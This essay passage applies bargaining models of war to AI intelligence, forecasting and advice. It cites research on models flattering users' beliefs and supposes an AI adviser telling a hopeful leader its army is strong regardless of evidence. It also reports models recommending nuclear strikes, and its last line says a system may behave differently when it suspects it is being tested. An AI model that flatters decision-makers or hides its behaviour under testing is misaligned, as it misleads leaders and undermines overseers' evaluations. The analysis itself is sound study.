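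The paper's first theorem generalises this, showing that peace becomes more likely when both parties have better information about their own stakes. A party that finds it has little to gain concedes sooner, and one that finds it has much to gain persists. Because the contest ends as soon as either gives way, the earlier concessions have the larger effect. A second theorem shows that better information also leaves both parties better off on average. Higher stakes make peace less likely. In one of the paper's examples, raising the average value of prevailing from 1/2 to 2/3 lowers the probability of peace from 87 to 81 per cent and leaves both parties worse off.

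The theorems hold only under strong assumptions. The parties start with the same prospects, and what one stands to gain is unrelated to what the other stands to gain. They are risk-neutral, their possible gains have an upper limit, and they receive no new information during the contest. They can't make offers or divide the prize. These contests also have several equilibria, and Sorokin and Winter select one by assuming that each party has a small chance of being a type that never concedes, then letting that chance shrink to zero.

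If only one party becomes better informed, the effect depends on whether the two were equally informed to begin with. If they were, a small improvement for one party still makes peace more likely, by half as much as the same improvement for both. If they were not, it can make peace less likely. In the paper's example, one party knows its stakes exactly and the other knows very little about its own. Peace is then almost certain, because the poorly informed party gives in almost immediately. As that party learns more, it can become less willing to give in, which lowers the probability of peace. Sorokin and Winter have not settled whether a large one-sided improvement could ever make peace less likely when the parties start equally informed, but their numerical searches found no such case.

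This result holds without either government learning about its enemy, so it would apply to an AI system that gave each a sounder estimate of what it was fighting for. That offers some hope for a long war in which both governments have lost sight of this. The result does not cover a government that learns how strong it is and then bargains.

*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) examines that case. One state makes a single offer, and the other can first pay to find out privately how strong it is, for instance through secret exercises or weapons tests. Suppose A and B both think there is a 0.6 chance that B is weak and a 0.4 chance that it is strong. War is then worth 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 55 = 37 to B, so A demands 63 and B accepts. But B now has a reason to investigate, because if it found that it was strong, it would do better to fight for 55 than to accept 37. The chance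 to find this out is worth 0.4 × (55 − 37) = 7.2. If investigating is cheap, A will expect B to have done it. A then faces the screening problem again, so it demands 75 and runs a 40 per cent risk of war, whereas there was no risk when neither side knew B's strength.

In the full model, war is most likely when learning is moderately expensive, because A cannot tell whether B knows its own strength and may make an offer suited to the wrong case. By making simulation and testing cheaper, AI could move a state from never learning to sometimes learning, which raises the risk of war, before learning becomes so cheap that everyone expects it. Learning can instead lower the risk when uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, because A may make a stingy offer that an uninformed B would reject but a B that discovers it is weak will accept.

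The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they model different situations. In Sorokin and Winter's contest, nobody can demand too much because the only choices are to concede or continue, whereas in Gibilisco and colleagues' model, war results from one side's attempt to get as much as it can from the other.

Sorokin and Winter also take each party's information as given, whereas governments decide how much to spend on it. Arena and Wolford (2012) model arming together with investment in learning about an opponent's capabilities. The running example shows why the two kinds of spending should be considered together. The 90 per cent signal is worth 7.2 to A at a starting belief of 0.6, where it cuts the risk of war by 36 points, and 9.3 at a starting belief of 0.4, where it creates a risk. A would therefore pay more for the signal where it makes war more likely. Suppose that for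 the same money A could buy weapons, visible to B, that raised its odds by 10 points against either kind of opponent. A could then demand 10 more from either kind, so the weapons would be worth 10 to it at both starting beliefs. It would choose the weapons over the signal in both cases, and at 0.6 the risk of war would stay at 40 per cent. These figures come from the running example, not from Arena and Wolford, but they show why a government that can afford good intelligence may not buy it even where it would make war less likely.

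### Advantages that work only in secret

Intelligence also helps a side fight better, for example by showing A where B's units are. But as with any secret advantage, B has no reason to concede more until it learns that A has it.

A often can't solve the problem by telling B, as Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but some capabilities depend almost entirely on secrecy. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their boats quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the United States took years to regain part of what it had lost. Simply claiming to have such a capability is unlikely to impress an opponent.

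Much AI-enabled intelligence would probably be hard to prove to an enemy without helping the enemy counter it. Suppose state A's system locates state B's mobile missile launchers from a pattern in their radio traffic. To prove this, A would have to tell B where the launchers were, and B would then look for whatever had given them away. The more easily B could change the pattern, the less A could safely reveal.

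Some AI advantages can be demonstrated, however. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that states are more likely to disclose a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary may struggle to counter it. An AI system that counts armoured divisions in satellite images might qualify, since a division is hard to hide even when an army knows it is being watched. A state can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false details of the technology. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft.

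Software is hard to display, though. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships were better but looked unimpressive because their missiles were inside the hull. An observer can see even less of an AI system. Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform worse than expected in combat because its users never practise with it, so A itself may not know how large its advantage is.

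Secrecy can also keep some of a government's own officials from knowing what its military can do. Green and Long describe war games in which officials without access to secret programmes had to take the programmes' effects on trust, as "magic pixie dust". A diplomat who knew no more than those officials would struggle to judge how much to demand.

So far, A has been the side that cannot prove its strength. David Lindsey shows that B may refuse to reveal its strength even when proof is free and completely convincing, as it was at Munfordville. Suppose B wins with probability 0.4 if A knows its plan of attack and prepares for it, and 0.6 if A prepares for the wrong one. If B reveals the plan, the two settle and equally split the 25 they save by not fighting, which leaves B with 40 − 15 + 12.5 = 37.5. If B hides the plan and fights, it can expect 60 − 15 = 45. A could avoid the war by offering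 45 at the outset, but won't do so if it thinks a surprise is unlikely. With these costs, B gains by hiding its plan and fighting if surprise adds more than 12.5 percentage points to its chance of winning. If automation halved both sides' costs, about 6 points would be enough.

In the usual screening model, only a strong B rejects the larger demand, so a refusal shows that B is strong. In David Lindsey's model, a refusal does not prove this, because a weak B may also refuse and fight. It too gains if A prepares for the wrong attack. War can even follow when A overestimates B, because A then spreads its defences against attacks that B cannot make.

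If A used AI to uncover B's plan, B could no longer surprise A. But B would lose its reason to fight only if it knew that A had found out. Otherwise, it would still expect 45 from war. If A told B, B could change the plan. Keeping the discovery secret may help A win the war, but it would not help either side avoid it.

Intelligence that everyone knows about does not have this problem, and some statistical evidence suggests that it discourages war. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, examined disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. States were significantly less likely to become involved in high-casualty disputes when either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they explain that satellites are an unusual form of spying because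 they work in the open. An attacker knows that the other side is watching and has less hope of surprise. A spy who finds a gap in the enemy's defences, by contrast, gives a government a reason to attack before the enemy closes it.

The result held when Early and Gartzke controlled for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But it is a correlation, and states with satellites may differ from other states in ways that these controls miss. It also concerns how serious disputes begin. Once a war has started, satellites may have less surprise to prevent, and the two sides need to agree on what comes next.

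### The case that mature AI would reduce misunderstanding

Sarah Kreps makes a more ambitious argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks mature artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can reason, learn and plan on their own across many fields, could simulate how a blockade or a round of sanctions would play out and how the other side would read it. If governments' forecasts of a move's consequences were close enough, they would not need to trust each other's intentions. Kreps thinks the dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. In her account, states and companies would build their own AGI systems, rather than rely on one run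 by the United Nations, and would agree on common ways of testing them and reporting results.

In the bargaining model, AI-enabled intelligence would mainly reduce mutual optimism, since the two sides would be more likely to estimate similar odds of winning if they ran the same information through similar systems. This would help in wars where the two staffs draw different conclusions from the same facts.

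AI simulation would help less with facts that one side is hiding. Suppose A and B agree on a simulator, and each enters the data on its own army. A weak B still gains 30 by passing for strong, so it will enter the data of a strong army. A therefore needs an independent way to check what B entered. Resolve is even harder to verify, because B's leaders may be unable to prove how much they would endure even if they wanted to.

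Kreps recognises part of this difficulty. The argument depends on enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress through published tests and the computing power in use, and Kreps accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival does not. Kreps answers that openness can grow in small, verifiable steps, since even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake. This is plausible in a crisis that neither side wants, but less so in the middle of a war, when the enemy could use the same data to decide where to strike.

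Other contributors to the collection doubt that the race would make anything clearer. Miles Brundage argues that competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety, so moving faster would add to the danger. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, and checking a rival's systems would require deep access to its military and economic secrets. Karl Mueller notes that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, which may differ from what it can do. Kreps concedes that shared systems could lead governments to make the same mistakes if they treated the output as neutral truth.

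Kreps describes systems that rivals would accept as a common reference, but no one has built them. The argument is a conjecture about how states would use this technology, supported by reasoning from past arms races.

### The visible front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a partial test, because so much of the fighting is visible. The Ukrainian army's Delta system lets soldiers follow the battlefield in real time on a phone. Legalov and Baryshnikov (2026) report in *Vrag na ladoni*, an article for the Russian-language broadcaster Radio Svoboda, that the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, praised Delta at a Senate hearing in May 2026. Ukraine also uses software from the American company Palantir, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors in near real time, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Commanders elsewhere may wait hours or days for information scattered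 across systems that do not share it quickly.

Outsiders can also follow a war closely. UNITED24 Media's *A Transparent Battlefield?* (2026) profiles Clément Molin, a 20-year-old student in France who maps the war from satellite images and videos posted online. In the summer of 2025 he located 3,200 Russian airstrikes over three months on one stretch of the front. Such analysis often contradicts Russian state media and sometimes precedes Ukraine's announcements that it has retaken territory. *Private Eyes in the Sky* uses survey experiments to show that commercial satellite images can also shift public opinion and weaken or reinforce what governments tell their citizens.

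Delta and open-source imagery should have different effects on bargaining. Delta mainly helps Ukraine's army fight. Russian commanders can see some of the results but not what is on Ukrainian screens, so they may not know how much of Ukraine's performance comes from better information. Both governments can see published images, and each knows the other can too. Such images are much closer to the open surveillance that Early and Gartzke associate with fewer serious disputes.

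That openness did not prevent the invasion. Russia massed its forces in full view, and NATO members condemned the build-up and threatened economic penalties. Before the attack, Gartzke and Early wrote that exposure had led a growing share of aggressors to scale down or reconsider, but was "not always enough". In a later article for 360info, they argued that Ukrainian soldiers already knew where Russia was preparing to strike and that satellites made aggression less useful. Both claims are consistent with the war starting and lasting for years.

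The war in Ukraine shows at most that a visible front is not enough to end a war. Nobody can know how it would have gone without Delta or commercial satellites. It might have lasted longer, or Ukraine might have lost sooner. The war also doesn't refute Kreps, because Russia and Ukraine have no shared simulation and neither has the kind of AI that Kreps has in mind.

AI may not be able to end wars just by making armies easier to count. Two governments can agree on where the front line runs and how many vehicles each side lost last month, and still disagree about whose soldiers, money and allies will last longer. They can also agree about all of that and keep fighting because neither trusts the other to respect a ceasefire. Maps and loss counts can't show which of these explains why a war continues. That would take evidence of what each government privately expects from another year of war.

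## Forecasting how a war will end

Two governments that agree on where the front line is may still expect different results from another year of war. An AI forecast of how the war would end could bring their expectations closer. If they came close enough, both sides would prefer a settlement to fighting on.

### How much disagreement a settlement can survive

In the running example, mutual optimism rules out a settlement only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.25. Let *a* be A's estimate of its chance of winning and *b* be B's estimate of A's chance. A expects 100*a* − 10 from war and will not take less. B expects 100(1 − *b*) − 15, so it will concede at most 100*b* + 15. A split can satisfy both only if 100*a* − 10 is no more than 100*b* + 15, which means that *a* can exceed *b* by at most 0.25, the joint cost of the war (25) as a share of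 the stake (100). This is the same limit as the sum of 1.25, because B's estimate of its own chance is 1 − *b*.

If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts A's chance at 0.45, the gap is 0.30. A wants at least 65 and B will concede at most 60, so they fight. This can happen even if only one side expects to win. If A put its chance at 0.45 and B put A's chance at 0.15, A would expect to lose, but the gap would still be 0.30.

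A forecast can make a settlement possible even if neither side fully believes it. Suppose an AI system puts A's chance at 0.6, and each side moves its own estimate one-sixth of the way towards that figure. A's estimate falls to 0.725 and B's rises to 0.475. The gap is now 0.25, just small enough for both to accept a split that gives A 62.5. A badly wrong forecast would narrow the gap by the same amount. If the system put A's chance at 0.9, the estimates would move to 0.775 and 0.525, and the two could settle at 67.5. Whether the sides can reach a deal depends on how much weight both give to the same forecast, while the forecast's accuracy affects how much each side gets.

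The forecaster's job would be harder if fighting cost less. If automation halved both sides' costs, the gap could be no more than 0.125, and each side would have to move seven-twelfths of the way.

### Whether rational states can both be optimistic

The usual explanation of mutual optimism is private information. For example, each state has watched its own army's exercises and been impressed. But Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that such optimism alone cannot lead rational states to fight.

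A dice game illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Suppose Alice thinks a 4 is good enough to play. Bob reasons the same way and plays only with a 4 or more, so with a 4 she can at best tie. Once both realise this, neither plays with a 4, and then a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only a 6 against a 6, where they would tie and still pay the fee, so nobody plays.

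In the same way, B's willingness to fight is evidence that B knows something encouraging, so A should lower its estimate of its own chance of winning. The proof averages each side's true chance of winning over all the situations in which both would choose war. The two averages must add up to one. In the running example, war is therefore worth 75 to the two sides together, while a settlement is worth 100, so they can't both be right to prefer war. Fey and Ramsay assume that the two sides start from the same beliefs, that war happens only if both choose it, and that either can opt for a settlement instead. The result still holds under some failures of reasoning, including when both sides ignore bad news.

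Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object to Fey and Ramsay's assumption that either side alone can choose a settlement over war. In one of their examples, both sides have full information, war is worth a quarter of the prize to each, and the available settlement gives one of them only a fifth. That side would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model its opponent can prevent the war by choosing the settlement. Real states can't impose peace on an enemy that prefers war, so they have to offer it better terms.

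Slantchev and Tarar also think that a bet is a poor model of war. Someone holding a low number has no reason to pretend to want to play, but a weak state may get better terms by looking ready for war. An opponent therefore learns much less from a state's apparent readiness to fight than Alice learns from Bob's willingness to play. To learn more, the opponent has to do something that a bluffer would find dangerous, and this creates a risk of war.

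Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this reply. In the simplest screening model, a refusal shows A that B is strong, and A would then like to make a better offer. War follows only because the model does not let A make one. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this depends on B having just two possible levels of strength. With three, a refusal leaves A unsure how strong B is, and A may make a second offer that the strongest B would also refuse. They add that if a state content with the status quo could always stop a war by reopening talks, it would never need to concede anything.

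Part of the dispute is about what counts as optimism. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when it is confident enough of facing a weak B to make the larger demand, and call B optimistic when it is strong. On that definition, war occurs in their basic model only when both are optimistic. But the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning may be much less than 0.25 apart. In the earlier strength example, A is 60 per cent sure that B is weak, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, while a strong B knows that the chance is 0.3. Both would rather accept a split that gave A 40 than fight. A demands 75 anyway, because that gamble is worth more to it on average than the safe demand of 45. It would switch to the safe demand only if its estimate fell below about 0.44, which is 0.14 above B's. A forecast may therefore have to bring the two estimates closer together than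 is needed to make a deal possible.

In later work, Fey and Ramsay assume that either side can start a war alone. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they conclude that mutual optimism is then neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. In another paper, they find that wars can start even when both sides are pessimistic about winning.

Fey and Ramsay do not dismiss disagreement about the odds, however. In *Mechanism design goes to war* (2008), they ask whether any negotiating procedure could guarantee peace between states that remain free to attack. None can if the joint cost of war is smaller than the gap between the strongest possible A's estimate of A's chance of winning and the strongest possible B's estimate of it. Suppose those estimates are 0.75 and 0.45, and war over a prize worth 100 would cost A 10 and B 15. The strongest A would need 65 and the strongest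 B would need 40, which is more than the 100 available. No mediator could rule out war by rearranging the talks, but an outsider could by contributing 5.

Slantchev and Tarar's argument fits real wars better, since a government that wants peace can rarely get it on terms its enemy finds worse than fighting. Still, as Fey and Ramsay's reasoning suggests, a government should take into account that an enemy that keeps fighting may know something the government doesn't. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders doing this in a crisis, but engineers could build a forecasting system that did it routinely.

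*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) finds that uncertainty about the other side's costs is much easier to overcome than uncertainty about its strength. If both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6, each does better by splitting what is in dispute 60–40 than by fighting, whatever its costs of war. A forecast that both sides trusted would give them those odds, although a side in a position to make demands might still hold out for more than its share.

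### A simulated war in place of a real one

If A and B both trusted such a forecast, they could in principle agree beforehand to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, and save the 25 that fighting would destroy. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows what a forecast would need to replace a war.

Whether a simulation could replace fighting depends on how the two sides use its results. If they ran it once and gave the winner everything, the loser would hold nothing and could still do better by fighting, which is Powell's objection to settling a war by lottery. If they ran it thousands of times and divided the territory according to how often each side won, A would get about 60 percent and B about 40 percent. Judged by the true odds of winning, both would then be better off than in a war.

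Optimism about winning would not stop the two sides from signing. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75, it expects the simulation to award it 75, and if B puts A's chance at 0.45, it expects to receive 55. Both prefer this to war, from which A expects 65 and B expects 40. The first obstacle to an agreement would be the data used in the simulation.

In the strength example, suppose the two sides agree that A will get 70 if the simulation shows that B is weak and 42 if it shows that B is strong. If B provides honest data, both sides do better than if A demands 75, because the agreement removes the 40 per cent risk of war. A expects 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 42 = 58.8 instead of 53, a weak B gets 30 instead of 25, and a strong B gets 58 instead of 55. But as with any shared simulator, a weak B would gain by entering a strong army's data. It would get 58 instead of 30, so A would not agree to be bound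 by the result.

Inspectors could check the data, but a strong B might refuse to take part. Suppose some of its strength comes from a plan that works only while A doesn't know it, and its chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 if the inspection revealed the plan. War would then be worth 35 to B instead of 55, and A could abandon the agreement and demand 65. A strong B would do better to keep its secret and fight. Because a strong B refuses inspection, a weak B can refuse too without revealing its weakness, so the secrets that might cause the war would also prevent the two sides from agreeing to simulate it.

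A sealed system could in theory take in both sides' secrets and return only the odds. One side could learn that the other was strong without learning how it planned to win. Each side would have to believe that nobody could extract its secrets or tamper with the calculation, and that the other side's inputs were genuine.

A and B might also disagree about which system to use. With 100 at stake, each percentage point in the forecast is worth 1, so each side has reason to favour whichever system gives it better odds. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay based on a summer research project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, warns that governments could run rival national services and cling to conflicting results, much as people politicised the models behind pandemic policy. Opaque systems would make this easier, and either side's system might have biases its users could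 not see. But the two sides could still reach a deal using different systems if the forecasts were close enough. If A's system put A's chance of winning at 0.70 and B's system put it at 0.50, A would want at least 60 and B would concede up to 65, so both would accept a settlement that gave A between 60 and 65.

A side that gets less than it had hoped for must still prefer the result to war. If A receives 60 under the simulation's result but still believes it has a 0.75 chance of winning, it would rather fight, because it expects 65 from war. A will accept 60 only if the simulation has lowered A's estimate of its chance of winning to 0.70 or less. Even a side that accepts the forecast may later have reasons to break the settlement, which is a problem of enforcement rather than forecasting.

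During a war, the two sides could build trust in an AI system by having it make sealed forecasts of coming battles and opening them afterwards. A government would find it harder to dismiss a system that had forecast the last twenty battles well than one with no record.

### How well AI forecasts conflict

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

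By this measure, AI had caught up with expert human forecasters on general questions by November 2025. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising agent then looks into their disagreements, and a statistical correction offsets the models' tendency to stay too close to 50 per cent. On ForecastBench, a widely used academic test, the system scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The difference was too small to show that either was better. On 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, where people bet on events, the system did worse than the market prices (0.1258 against 0.1106), but combining the two gave better results than the market alone.

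A forecaster can therefore be useful without being the best one available. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested this using four open models, without access to the news, on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model had a Brier score about 25 per cent worse than the existing forecasts, yet adding the models' forecasts improved the existing ones by 3.35 per cent. The models helped more where fewer people had taken part in the market or crowd, and only about half as much when they were given the existing forecast first. A general staff is a small crowd, so it might gain from a model that forecasts independently, even one less accurate than its own analysts. This is an extrapolation, because the questions covered many subjects besides war.

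*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) is a more direct test, based on the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Li, Li and Zhou picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave five models only the news published before each one. The models had finished training before the war, so they could not have memorised what happened. They were asked 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran might disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and whether the United States might send ground troops.

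Each forecast received a score based on its distance from the outcome. A perfect forecast would score 1, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects, at 0.79, and worst on the spread of the war and on political signals, both at 0.67. The questions most relevant to ending the war came on 6 March, after Iran apologised to its neighbours. They included whether Iran might seek a ceasefire and whether the fighting might ease. The models averaged 0.61 on these questions, their second-lowest score across the 11 moments, but there were only four questions, so one surprise could have changed the average considerably.

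These scores are hard to compare with Brier scores, because this method rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a model will average 0.58 by forecasting 70 per cent and 0.70 by forecasting 100 per cent. The researchers also treated events that had not occurred by the time of writing as if they never would. That left at least a week for each question, but some of those events may have happened later.

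At each moment Li and colleagues also asked how and when the war would end, but they did not score the answers. Before the strikes, all five models forecast a fairly quick resolution and described the American build-up mainly as pressure for a deal. By 6 March they forecast a messy, indirect ceasefire, with a lasting political settlement months or years away. Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecast changed from a ceasefire framework within two to eight weeks to a formal one within six to twelve weeks. It is sensible to revise a forecast as news arrives, but two governments that had consulted the same model a week apart could have come away with quite different expectations.

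The study also hints that rival systems with the same information would usually agree, but not always. The five models came from American and Chinese companies, and their reasoning usually led to similar overall judgements, with average scores between 0.63 and 0.75. But on the questions that followed Israel's ground invasion of Lebanon, including whether more countries would join the war, scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

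Wars that get little press coverage may be harder to forecast. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared English-language news coverage of 22 countries and found 224 times as many articles per violent event or protest for Israel, the most covered, as for Myanmar, the least covered. Its main test asked two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level, given only the country's name and the dates. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in the 120 cases from the most covered countries, although five of them did escalate.

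Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when forecasts catch more real escalations and raise fewer false alarms. Over 660 test cases, Llama scored 0.374 and GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as predicting escalation every time. A simple statistical model using eleven figures on recent violence scored 0.402. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the language models had no recent data. But when Nemkova gave them three months of event counts, Llama's score fell to 0.252 and GPT-4o's to 0.168. Newer systems that search the news themselves might do much better. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a model that performs well on a heavily reported war will also perform well on an obscure one.

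### When the participants react to the forecast

Forecasting a war's outcome differs from forecasting most events because the people who decide the outcome may read the forecast. Widely available AI forecasts could make later predictions harder in competitive settings such as financial markets, as Alur and colleagues note, and wars are even more competitive.

Suppose that A would have a 75 per cent chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. B has an ally that sends more weapons the worse B's prospects look, so each point above 50 per cent in a published forecast of A's chance lowers A's true chance by half a point. Publishing 75 per cent would lower A's chance to 62.5 per cent and make the forecast wrong. A forecast of about 67 per cent would be right, because the ally's response would bring A's chance down to that level. But to find that figure, the forecaster has to know how the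 ally will respond. If the ally tended instead to abandon a losing side, a forecast that A would probably win could help A win, and A would have reason to promote it whether or not it was accurate.

The enemy can also make itself harder to predict. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* notes that a state can randomize its actions or hide what it is building, and cites Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in which states that start with no secrets choose to create some. According to the essay, better prediction will probably reduce the risk of war between a great power and a small one that can't respond in kind, but change little between two great powers. This is a conjecture, and a small power might find easy ways to be unpredictable.

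A forecaster of wars would also struggle to build a track record. Alur and colleagues could draw on 322 prediction markets that closed within about seven weeks, whereas Min's data contain 92 interstate wars in two centuries. And if a forecast persuades both sides to settle, nobody finds out who would have won. People could check forecasts only for wars that continued anyway, and those may differ from the wars a forecast could end. Forecasts of battles and losses are easier to check, but a system could be right about next month's front line and still be wrong about which government will give in first.

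## Opaque AI assessments and misperception

A government can use a forecast of how a war will end only if it can judge how much to trust the forecast. Better intelligence may not correct misperception, because a government that misperceives a war already has the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

AI might correct such mistakes or add to them. An inaccurate assessment does little harm if its user knows how it tends to go wrong. If A knows that its system overstates A's chance of winning by 15 points, A can subtract 15. An opaque assessment is harder to handle because its user can't tell how the system reached it or how much confidence it deserves. The user may ignore it even when it is right.

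### How much error a settlement can survive

In the original example, A's true chance of winning is 0.6, and war costs A 10 and B 15. Suppose each side's AI system overestimates that side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A then puts its chance at 0.7 and wants at least 60, while B puts A's chance at 0.5 and will concede up to 65, so they can still settle. If each system overestimates by 15 points, the two estimates of A's chance are 0.75 and 0.45, as in the earlier case where no deal was acceptable to both.

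Errors in the other direction make a settlement easier. If both systems understated their own side's chances by 15 points, A would accept as little as 35 and B would concede as much as 90. But a side that underrates itself may accept worse terms than it needed to. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, notes that analysts have wrongly pressed countries under attack to sue for peace. In February 2022, many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

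Opacity adds a separate risk, because A may misjudge how accurate its system is. In the earlier case, A starts out 40 per cent sure that B is weak and has a system that classifies B as weak or strong. If the system is right only 55 per cent of the time and A knows this, A will ignore it, demand 45 and avoid war. If A believes that the system is right 90 per cent of the time, it will demand 75 whenever the system classifies B as weak. The risk of war is then the probability that B is strong multiplied by the probability that the system is wrong, which is 0.6 × 0.45, or 27 per cent. A might not discover the mistake from its average results, which fall only from 45 to 44.85, because its gains from weak opponents almost offset its losses from war.

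Too little trust can be just as harmful. Suppose A starts out 60 per cent sure that B is weak and has a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, but treats it as right only 60 per cent of the time. A will then demand 75 whatever the system's assessment, and the risk of war will be 40 per cent instead of 4 per cent.

### Rival systems and rival advice

Governments at war are unlikely to rely on the same AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to an imagined war between humans and AI, and argues that the two might disagree about their odds of winning partly because they would analyse the same information differently. Two states whose systems had learned from different data could have a milder version of this problem.

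The choice of AI model can substantially affect the advice given in a simulated nuclear crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 76 escalation scenarios, varying the country each model advised and some of the wording. The models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so national origin alone does not explain the difference. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

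The same model often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A leader who asked only once could mistake an answer that depended a good deal on chance for the model's consistent judgement.

Language can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In a version where the nuclear power was already winning, an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. The same English prompt with an instruction to reason in Japanese produced launches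 in 37 per cent of runs. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. Few officials would think to ask which language a system had reasoned in, or expect it to matter this much.

These experiments measured recommendations, not estimates of who would win, so they can't show how much two governments' estimates would differ. Li, Li and Zhou found that rival models mostly reached similar judgements about the war with Iran. Disagreement could also arise inside one government. Erskine and Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, “war”* that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and that each may build its own system. A president could then receive several conflicting AI assessments during a crisis, with no obvious way to choose between them.

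### Advisers who want something else

Leaders rarely gather intelligence themselves, so they depend on advisers who may want a different outcome. In a preliminary paper, *War as an Internal Information Problem*, Davis (2021) shows that this dependence alone can cause a war. In the model, the leader of country A knows everything about country B but does not know how strong A's own army is. A's intelligence agency and B both know. Davis accepts that B would hardly ever know A's army better than A's leader does, but assumes it to show that war can happen without any uncertainty about the enemy.

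Suppose, as in the earlier strength example, that A would win with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so B will concede up to 75 or 45 respectively. An honest agency would tell the leader the army's true strength, the leader would demand the most B would concede, and there would be no war. But suppose the agency values victory at 200, while the leader values it at 100. If the army is weak, war is worth 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the agency, more than the 45 A could get in a settlement. The agency therefore reports that the army is strong, the leader demands 75, and B refuses.

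The leader knows what the agency wants and so learns nothing when the agency reports a strong army. A leader who already thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the army was strong still does better by demanding 75, which carries a 40 per cent risk of war. In Davis's model the agency tells the truth when the army has no chance of winning, because it doesn't want a hopeless war either. A milder bias may do no harm. If the agency valued victory at 150, war with a weak army would be worth only 35 to it, and it would do better to report honestly.

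An AI adviser has no budget to defend or career to advance, so it lacks some of an agency's usual reasons to slant its reports, but it may have other biases. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin 2026) cites research showing that language models adjust their answers to what their users believe. An AI that told a hopeful leader the army was strong, whatever the evidence, would have the same effect as one biased toward war.

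The leader might also find it harder to correct for this bias. Suppose the leader thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the army is strong, and the adviser always reports that it is strong. A leader who knew this about the adviser would ignore the report, demand 45 and avoid war, while one who believed the report would demand 75 and run a 70 per cent risk of war.

AI would not necessarily remove the agency from the process either. Somebody still has to supply the data and word the question, and an agency that wanted war could influence both. The leader might then give the agency's case more weight because it would seem to come from a neutral machine.

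A government can test an AI adviser in ways it could not test a general. It can ask the same question a thousand times, reword it, or have the system answer as the enemy's adviser. But a system may behave differently when it has reason to think it is being tested.

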